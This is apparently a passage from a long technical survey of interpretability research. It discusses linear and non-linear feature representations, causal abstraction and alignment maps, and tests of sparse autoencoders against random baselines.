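The repair was therefore a good one, and progressive in Lakatos's sense, but the general hypothesis had barely predicted it. That hypothesis implied only that some linear description would be found, and if "mine" and "yours" had failed too, researchers could have tried a third description. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with an unsupervised method. This supports the claim that such models represent the board more than the claim that they must do so linearly.

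### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) raised a different challenge in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asking whether some features need more than one dimension. Latitude and longitude together take up two dimensions, but they can be separated into two one-dimensional features. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such features and found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, in calendar order.

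If we number the days α = 0 to 6, an ideal circle gives each day the coordinates (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7):

| Day | α | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

Adding β days means rotating by the angle 2πβ/7. Starting at Friday and adding five days gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. A single line cannot represent this because the week repeats in a cycle. A linear probe can still easily read off a day, though. The dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

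To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar prompts about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then moved a model's activation to the position of another day on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole layer from a prompt with the other day. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so the presence of a circle is not by itself evidence that a model uses it.

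These interventions show that the model can get the day mentioned in the prompt from the circle, but not that it calculates by moving around the circle. Llama 3.1 8B also arranges months in a circle, but inferring its algorithm from that geometry would give the wrong answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that the model computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in the ordinary way and then converting 14 into February.

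The circle also does not seem to be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time in general. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with the 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

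Time of day seems to have its own direction, while the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. This gives some reason to count the weekdays as seven features with one direction each, although neighbouring directions would then overlap far more than superposition usually allows. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are inherently discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might be represented differently.

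Olah responded to the circles in a 2024 note. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024), he argued that the hypothesis's important claim is that features are directions, not that each has only one dimension. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. They proposed a revised superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sums of irreducible features of a few dimensions each. But they found few multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and said they did not know why.

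### Storing by size instead of direction

Csordás and colleagues found a way of encoding information that the revised hypothesis does not cover either. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and store their memory in a single vector. The networks had to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them.

The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the vector and a set of dimensions for each position. They then replaced those dimensions with the values from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with the matching symbols swapped. This worked in large networks. They next tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and this also worked in medium-sized networks. Neither approach worked in the smallest networks,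 although these still repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

The smallest networks turned out to store each new symbol at a smaller scale than the last. The number 314 works in a similar way. It stores three digits on a single line, and their sizes tell us which is which. But no weighted sum with 314 as its only input returns the middle digit for every such number. We have to remove the 300 first. Csordás and colleagues call these codes *onion representations*, because one reaches a layer by peeling off those outside it. Roughly,

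*h* ≈ Σ *s*_j *e*(symbol_j),

where *e* gives each symbol a vector and the scale *s*_j depends on its position *j*. To replace A with B at position *j*, they added *s*_j(*e*(B) − *e*(A)).

The accuracy of each kind of edit depended on the size of the network:

| Type of edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
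| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The search for subspaces might have failed only because the method works poorly on small networks, so Csordás and colleagues also tried it on a small control network that solved a copying task differently. It succeeded there. The positive results are less conclusive than they look, because both the linear edit and the onion edit work in the largest networks. A successful edit does not rule out other codes, just as finding a circuit that performs a task does not rule out other circuits that perform it.

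In Garg and colleagues' terms, the onion code lacks linear accessibility. It is still approximately a sum of vectors, as linear representation requires, but the vectors for the same symbol at different positions share a direction and differ only in length, so a dot product cannot distinguish them.

### The evidence in 2026

Lee and colleagues collected the forms that researchers had reported up to 2026:

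| Form | Examples of what it encodes | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sentiment, latitude and longitude, truthfulness, the Golden Gate Bridge | Many language models |
| Circle | Days, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in addition, the periodic table | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 |
| Onion | Symbols by position | Small GRUs |
| Closeness to a central point | Handwritten digits, the word "an" | DINOv2, GPT-2 Large |
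| No linear form found | Relations such as company to chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

Most of the listed features are directions, but the list is not a representative sample. Researchers choose which features to test, and most of their tools, including sparse autoencoders, can find only directions or combinations of them. Results also depend on the test. Early word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, seemed to encode relations as constant differences, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". One set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

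According to Lee and colleagues, the main proofs that training favours linear features apply only to a network's last layer. These proofs do not explain most of the evidence, because experiments have found the clearest linear features in the middle layers and most of the nonlinear ones in the last layer.

### A family of hypotheses

The findings in this list do not all concern the same claim. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. A feature can be defined as a displacement, such as the one between "king" and "queen", a probe that detects a concept, one term in a sum, or a whole subspace.

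Suppose we double the first coordinate of every vector in the earlier example with "cat" and "happy". If the next layer's weights change to compensate, the network still computes the same function. The vector for "cat" changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and its probe from (1, −1) to (½, −1), so the reading is still 1. But the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "happy" shrinks from 45 degrees to about 27. Claims about sums and readings still hold after this change, but claims that two concepts lie at a certain angle do not. A *group action* specifies which such transformations change only how we describe the network.

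Some architectures allow these transformations exactly. In standard attention, one can stretch a head's query vectors along one direction and shrink its key vectors along the same direction by the same factor without changing the output. The angle between two key vectors is therefore a property of one set of weights, not of the function the network computes. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produced this set of weights and no other, but they argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion should show that the angle recurs in other training runs. That seems right, and it gives a practical way to check whether a claim meets their rather abstract demand.

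With the claims separated, the two main counterexamples no longer refute the same things:

| Claim | Weekday circle | Onion code |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has one dimension | Against, unless each day is a feature | Against |
| Each feature has its own linear subspace | Fits | Against |
| Activations are sums of feature vectors | Fits | Roughly fits |
| A dot product, with a threshold if needed, reads each feature | Fits | Against |

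### Between all and some

Critics often say that the strong version of the hypothesis is false and the weak version is too weak to test. They are right about the strong version if it covers every feature of every neural network, because the small GRUs refute that. But the GRUs are far from refuting it for large language models. In those models, circular features refute only the one-dimensional form of the hypothesis, and Smith's version, which covers "nearly all" features, could still hold despite several exceptions.

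Lee and colleagues object that a defender of the weak version can always answer a counterexample with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" But the weak version claims only that some features are linear, so one good example is enough to make it true, and there are many. It is better described as settled than as untestable. However, it gives researchers no reason to expect the next feature they study to be linear, which is what they assume when they use it to justify a method.

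Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time. The feature is linearly represented there if, for some *W* and *b*, *Wh*(*x*) + *b* estimates it with an average error below a limit fixed in advance. A separate claim, that the model uses this representation, requires that intervening on the representation change the output accordingly. Experiments can refute either claim. This makes the hypothesis testable but less general, because even many true claims of this kind would not imply that another is true.

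A version of the hypothesis that is easier to refute would specify in advance which features are linear. The best candidate in the survey comes from Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied relations such as country to capital. They tried to use a linear map to calculate the model's representation of the second item from its representation of the first. This tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data and to fail for rare ones. Anyone with access to the data could therefore count how often a new pair occurs and predict the result before training a probe. Nobody has yet established that frequency causes the linearity. Also, a map between two representations is a different member of Yao and colleagues' family from a direction for one concept.

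The GRU experiments suggest another condition, that networks store items in separate subspaces when they have enough room. If so, a linear code should replace a nonlinear one as the network gets larger on the same task. This happened in the GRUs, but the idea came from those results, so it still needs to be tested on other networks and tasks.

A third test uses *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour, such as flattery, more or less likely. If a single direction encodes the behaviour, the same vector should work on every prompt, but it often works on some prompts and has the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 datasets of behaviours in a Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar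 directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can measure both before steering. Braun concludes that steering fails where one direction approximates the behaviour poorly, though noisy examples could also make the differences point in different directions. Different styles of prompt also produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which is evidence against each behaviour having one true direction.

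Some researchers use linearity without claiming anything about how networks store features. Lee and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for the grammatical structure of sentences in a model's activations. They allowed only linear probes, because a more powerful probe might have learned to parse the sentences itself and found grammar in activations that did not encode it. Linearity was a precondition of their test, and the probe's success is informative because the restriction could have made it fail. The same restriction matters even more when researchers try to match a whole algorithm to a network.

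## Matching networks to algorithms: what happens without the linearity assumption

Researchers who want to explain a whole computation can write down an algorithm and check whether the network carries it out. The usual formal account of this check is *causal abstraction*, under which an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm affects its output in the same way that changing the corresponding part of the network affects the network's output. But researchers have to choose which part of the network corresponds to each step, and if they can choose any correspondence at all, the check cannot fail.

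### An algorithm, a network and a swap

A standard example is *hierarchical equality*. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both mismatch, and "no" if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then checks whether B1 and B2 are equal. We can draw this algorithm as a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. We can also intervene on the graph by overwriting one variable and running the rest of the algorithm.

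Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that follows this algorithm. A simpler version, for objects that are either 0 or 1, is

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3),

y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2),

where y = 0 means "yes". An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Here, B1 is "match" when h1 = h2, and B2 is "match" when h3 = h4.

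An *interchange intervention* tests this translation by patching. We patch the activations that stand for one variable from a source input into the network's run on a base input, make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the answers:

| | Input | h1, h2, h3, h4 | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | match | mismatch | no |
| Source | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | mismatch | match | no |
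| Base with B1 from source | | 1, 0, 0, 1 | mismatch | mismatch | yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap, and the network outputs "yes", although it outputs "no" for both original inputs. A wrong alignment, such as matching B1 with h1 alone, would fail. With a source that begins with (0, 1), the swap would replace a 0 with a 0, and the network would still output "no". The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

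Networks that learn the task from examples are less tidy. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), looking at the weights of such a network gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Geiger and his co-workers could not find groups of neurons that stood for B1 and B2, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents the method, called distributed alignment search. Researchers first decide how many dimensions each variable gets. The swap is then

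*h*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*_base), with the coordinates for B1 taken from φ(*h*_source)),

where φ is an invertible map. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the researchers measure the accuracy on new examples.

In the original method, φ can only rotate the space, so the search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. Because training rewards φ for producing the algorithm's answers, a flexible enough φ might learn to produce them without relying much on the network.

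### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen in principle. If φ can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
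- Distinct inputs keep distinct activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer can be reached, meaning that some activation makes the network choose it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, ignoring rounding. In their small trained network, no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced identical activations. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although this seems rare in practice.

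The proof works by letting φ memorise the right answers. A line has more points than there are inputs, so if the inputs are numbered, φ can rewrite each activation so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, the activation for input 17 might become (17, 17, 17). The first coordinate can then stand for B1, because the input determines whether the first pair matches.

If we take B1 from input 42 and everything else from input 17, we get (42, 17, 17), a combination that no single input produces. φ⁻¹ has to map it to some activation, but so far nothing determines which. We therefore compute the algorithm's output for this combination and choose an unused activation that makes the network produce the same output. The third condition guarantees that at least one activation produces this output. Small changes to that activation don't change the output, so there are enough such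 activations for all possible combinations. We can't choose an activation for (17, 17, 17), because φ⁻¹ has to map it back to the one it came from. The network must therefore already produce the correct output on ordinary inputs, which is why the last condition is necessary.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The network never has to compare the objects in a pair, because whoever constructs φ has already made the comparisons. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

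### Good matches with untrained networks

They therefore tried to learn such maps, using a reversible neural network as φ. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons and represented each object as a list of four random numbers. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both B1 and B2 matched the first layer much better than the third. A researcher might have concluded that the network computes the two comparisons early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons take place.

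Non-linear maps also hid the difference between two algorithms on another task. One algorithm computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and the other computes "Q and (P or R)", so they always give the same answer. Linear maps matched the second algorithm better, especially in later layers, but non-linear maps matched both almost perfectly.

Non-linear maps matched algorithms even to networks that could not do the task. The most complex maps matched small networks with random weights to an algorithm for hierarchical equality with over 80% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues also tested four sizes of Pythia language model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps matched it to randomly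 initialised models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

These models violate the theorem's last condition, so the theorem does not predict the results. The results are possible because every scored run included a swap, so φ could change every answer. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out and the model fails as usual.

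Matching failed for a third hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step. Accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it got no higher than 55% even on the training examples. The map was probably too small to implement the complicated function in the proof, so its size acted as an arbitrary restriction.

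Training still affected how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training.

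### What linearity contributes

A perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence that a network follows an algorithm, because under the theorem's conditions a map that gives a perfect score always exists. A test restricted to rotations can fail, and with linear maps the algorithms did fail in some layers. The method therefore needs some restriction on the map, and most researchers have chosen linearity.

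The linearity assumption may still be false. If a rotation fails to match a network to an algorithm, the network may not follow that algorithm, or it may store the intermediate results non-linearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss an algorithm the network follows, but allowing non-linear maps can lead them to find one it doesn't follow. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

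Requiring the map to be linear does not always prevent false matches either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, so even a high score with a linear map does not prove that the network has the variable. In an example with a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The study still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, since the variable could be encoded non-linearly.

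### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had a similar problem with the claim that a physical system performs a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is in a different physical state at each of four moments, so we can label them A, B, A and B and say that the rock ran the automaton. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the right structure. If they are right, even rocks and walls run programs, so running a program can't explain what is special about minds.

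David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such labels cover only what the rock happened to do. To implement a computation, the rock would also have to behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. He added that the states of interesting computations have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the computation requires.

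Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's first demand, since every interchange intervention tests what would have happened if a variable had been different. As Geiger and colleagues point out, this makes Sutter and colleagues' result a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. The map Sutter and colleagues construct correctly predicts the result of every such swap, not just the ones that came up.

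The weak point is the demand for separate parts. In the proof, the part that stands for B1 is a coordinate that may depend on every neuron in the layer and identifies the entire input. Chalmers could reasonably refuse to count it as a part of the network. But interpretability researchers cannot require each variable to have its own neurons, because even the small network trained on hierarchical equality would fail that test. They have to allow some translation, and the dispute is over how much to allow.

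### Cheap implementation, costly explanation

Geiger and colleagues mostly accept the triviality result. They are inclined to say that a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it, because anyone who has the translation can in principle control the network perfectly. For example, setting B1 to "mismatch" produces the answer that the algorithm predicts. But Geiger and colleagues think many of these implementations don't explain much.

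They give the example of a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and also computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no component for whether the second pair matches. But we can define "the second pair matches" as "the circuit's two results agree", which is always correct. We can also change the circuit in ways that have the same effects as changing B1 or B2 in the algorithm. For example, setting B1 to "mismatch" means replacing the function that computes the final answer with one that checks whether the second pair mismatches. By their definition, the circuit implements the algorithm, although many people would deny that it works that way.

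According to Geiger and colleagues, this reluctance reflects what we want from an explanation. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child does the task with shapes and faces. If she compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, we can expect her to do it with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she failed, we would conclude that she had not learned the general algorithm. A good explanation of a network should support similar predictions about new inputs and further training.

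They cite some evidence that such predictions work. A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used them to predict whether language models would correctly answer variants of a task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variants could use different currencies. Models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

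This reply preserves a definition of implementation, but it doesn't help interpretability researchers much. When they say that a network implements an algorithm, they usually mean to explain the network's behaviour, so they still need to restrict the map, now as a condition for a good explanation. The control that an unrestricted map offers is also less useful than it sounds, because to build the map in the proof, one must already know what the algorithm would answer for every combination of inputs.

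### Choosing a restriction

One option is to prefer simpler maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer, so a map cannot amplify weakly encoded information into a strong signal. Another option is to report how complex a map each algorithm needs. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest this could be informative, because simple maps worked only on trained networks. But researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and proposed several solutions, such as checking how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, but did not settle it.

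Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on prediction suggests a different criterion, that the match should hold on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. In their main experiment with language models, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test sentences contained only new names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a linear map worked reasonably well. The 100% scores on untrained models may therefore have depended on familiar names.

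The new names revealed a difference between the trained and untrained models that new sentences with old names had not. An analogy from Joshi and colleagues fits this result: a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

However, success on new inputs does not always show that the network implements the algorithm. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the test inputs were newly drawn random numbers, and non-linear maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. A flexible map can learn a general rule instead of just memorising examples. If it learns to compare the objects itself, it will succeed on new inputs even if the network never compares them.

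The choice of restriction can be tested, but not by comparing accuracy, because linear maps are a special case of non-linear ones and the best non-linear map will always fit the training data at least as well as the best linear one. Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. They feel that this favours the linear representation hypothesis, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

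Networks whose inner workings are already known provide a better test. A class of maps is too permissive if it matches an algorithm to random networks that cannot do the task, and too restrictive if it misses variables known to be there. Linear maps, for example, would miss the symbols that small recurrent networks store by magnitude. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This makes linear maps a reasonable first choice for such models, although most searches could only have found linearly stored variables.

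Researchers can therefore treat the restriction as a precondition in any single study and test it as an empirical claim over many studies. They have to fix it before they see the score, because otherwise they could loosen it until the algorithm fits. They can reject it if, in study after study, untrained networks keep passing under it or known variables keep being missed. The result may differ across kinds of networks and tasks, as Geiger and colleagues expect, so a restriction that has worked for one small network still needs to be checked on a large one.

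## Sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

Researchers have to know which variables to look for before they can match an algorithm to a network. When they don't, they often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find directions in a model's activations without needing a list of concepts. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of the directions they found seemed to represent recognisable concepts. But an SAE returns directions for any vectors it receives, just as a flexible alignment map can fit an algorithm to an untrained network. Two groups therefore compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which they had randomised either the model or part of the SAE.

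### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. They call its hidden units *latents*. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder calculates how active each latent is:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

*x̂* = Σ *z*_j *d*_j,

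where *d*_j is the direction that belongs to latent *j*. (Some versions add a constant vector.) Together, these directions form the SAE's dictionary. It usually contains many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, and an SAE with 32 latents per dimension has 73,728 latents.

Training minimises the average of

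loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*_j|.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

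The decoder can only add directions together, which builds in the assumption that features are linear. The penalty adds the assumption that few features are active at once. The loss doesn't require a latent to mean anything to people, but researchers assume that it does when they label the latents one at a time.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope that the sparsest good reconstruction will use the model's own features, but it may not. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose it represents a blue square by adding a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, which are at right angles and each have strength 1. If the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, an SAE with one latent for each direction has a penalty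 of 2λ. An SAE with a single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with strength √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. A large SAE can therefore lower its loss by learning the nine combinations of colour and shape instead of the model's six features.

### Scoring labels automatically

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write and check the labels. In a typical procedure, one model receives up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The latent's *automated interpretability score* is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

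Another version of this test is *fuzzing*, in which the language model is given passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those words activate the latent. In *simulation*, it predicts how strongly each word activates the latent. All of these scores measure how well a label predicts when a latent is active, but not whether the model being studied uses the latent's direction for anything.

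### Readable latents in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- **Step 0:** the model's original weights, before any training.
- **Re-randomised with embeddings:** new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
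- **Re-randomised without embeddings:** the same, but with the trained vectors that represent words at the model's input and output left in place.

In a control experiment, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions scored lower in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap narrowed in larger models. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones.

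A different measure did separate them. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share *p*_t of its activity that fell on each token *t*, a token being a word or part of a word. They then calculated the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*_t log *p*_t,

which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random ones it stayed low. One latent in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" whether it referred to tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In random models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

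An untrained model can have readable latents because text already has a sparse structure. Suppose the input vectors have the form *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* has few non-zero entries and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Toy experiments suggested that random networks can even make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes.

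Some SAE researchers were not very surprised. They discussed the result in a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a reference to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. One commenter argued that the scores were similar because latents for single words are the easiest to label. The commenter also cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The random model also produced many single-word latents, but the researchers could not make sense of the other latents and concluded that training creates structure that the text alone does not. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2024 study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

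These replies are good evidence that SAEs can pick up something a model has learned, which Heap and colleagues do not deny. But the replies also concede that a high average score does not show that an SAE has done so.

### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They measured reconstruction by

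explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the data),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting and 43% in the other.

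This is strong evidence that a good reconstruction does not require the right dictionary, but the test was harsh. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in magnitude, so twenty active features of strength 1 add interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to a linear reading of any other feature. If this interference is roughly normally distributed, about 40 inactive features will give a reading above 1, twice the number of active ones. With 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 160 active at once, only about five inactive features would give a reading that high.

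Heap and colleagues ran an easier test, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at once. Their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. So SAEs can find true features under some conditions, but nobody knows how closely either test resembles a real model.

### Baselines with random parts

Since nobody knows a real model's features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that they had partly prevented from learning:

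- **Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary consists of random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so each can turn by at most 37 degrees.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. The SAE learns only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

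Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, the comparison included two other common tests. *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures how accurately that latent alone predicts the concept. *Causal editing* tries to change one fact about something while preserving the others. For example, it transfers some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

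The baselines came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
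| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

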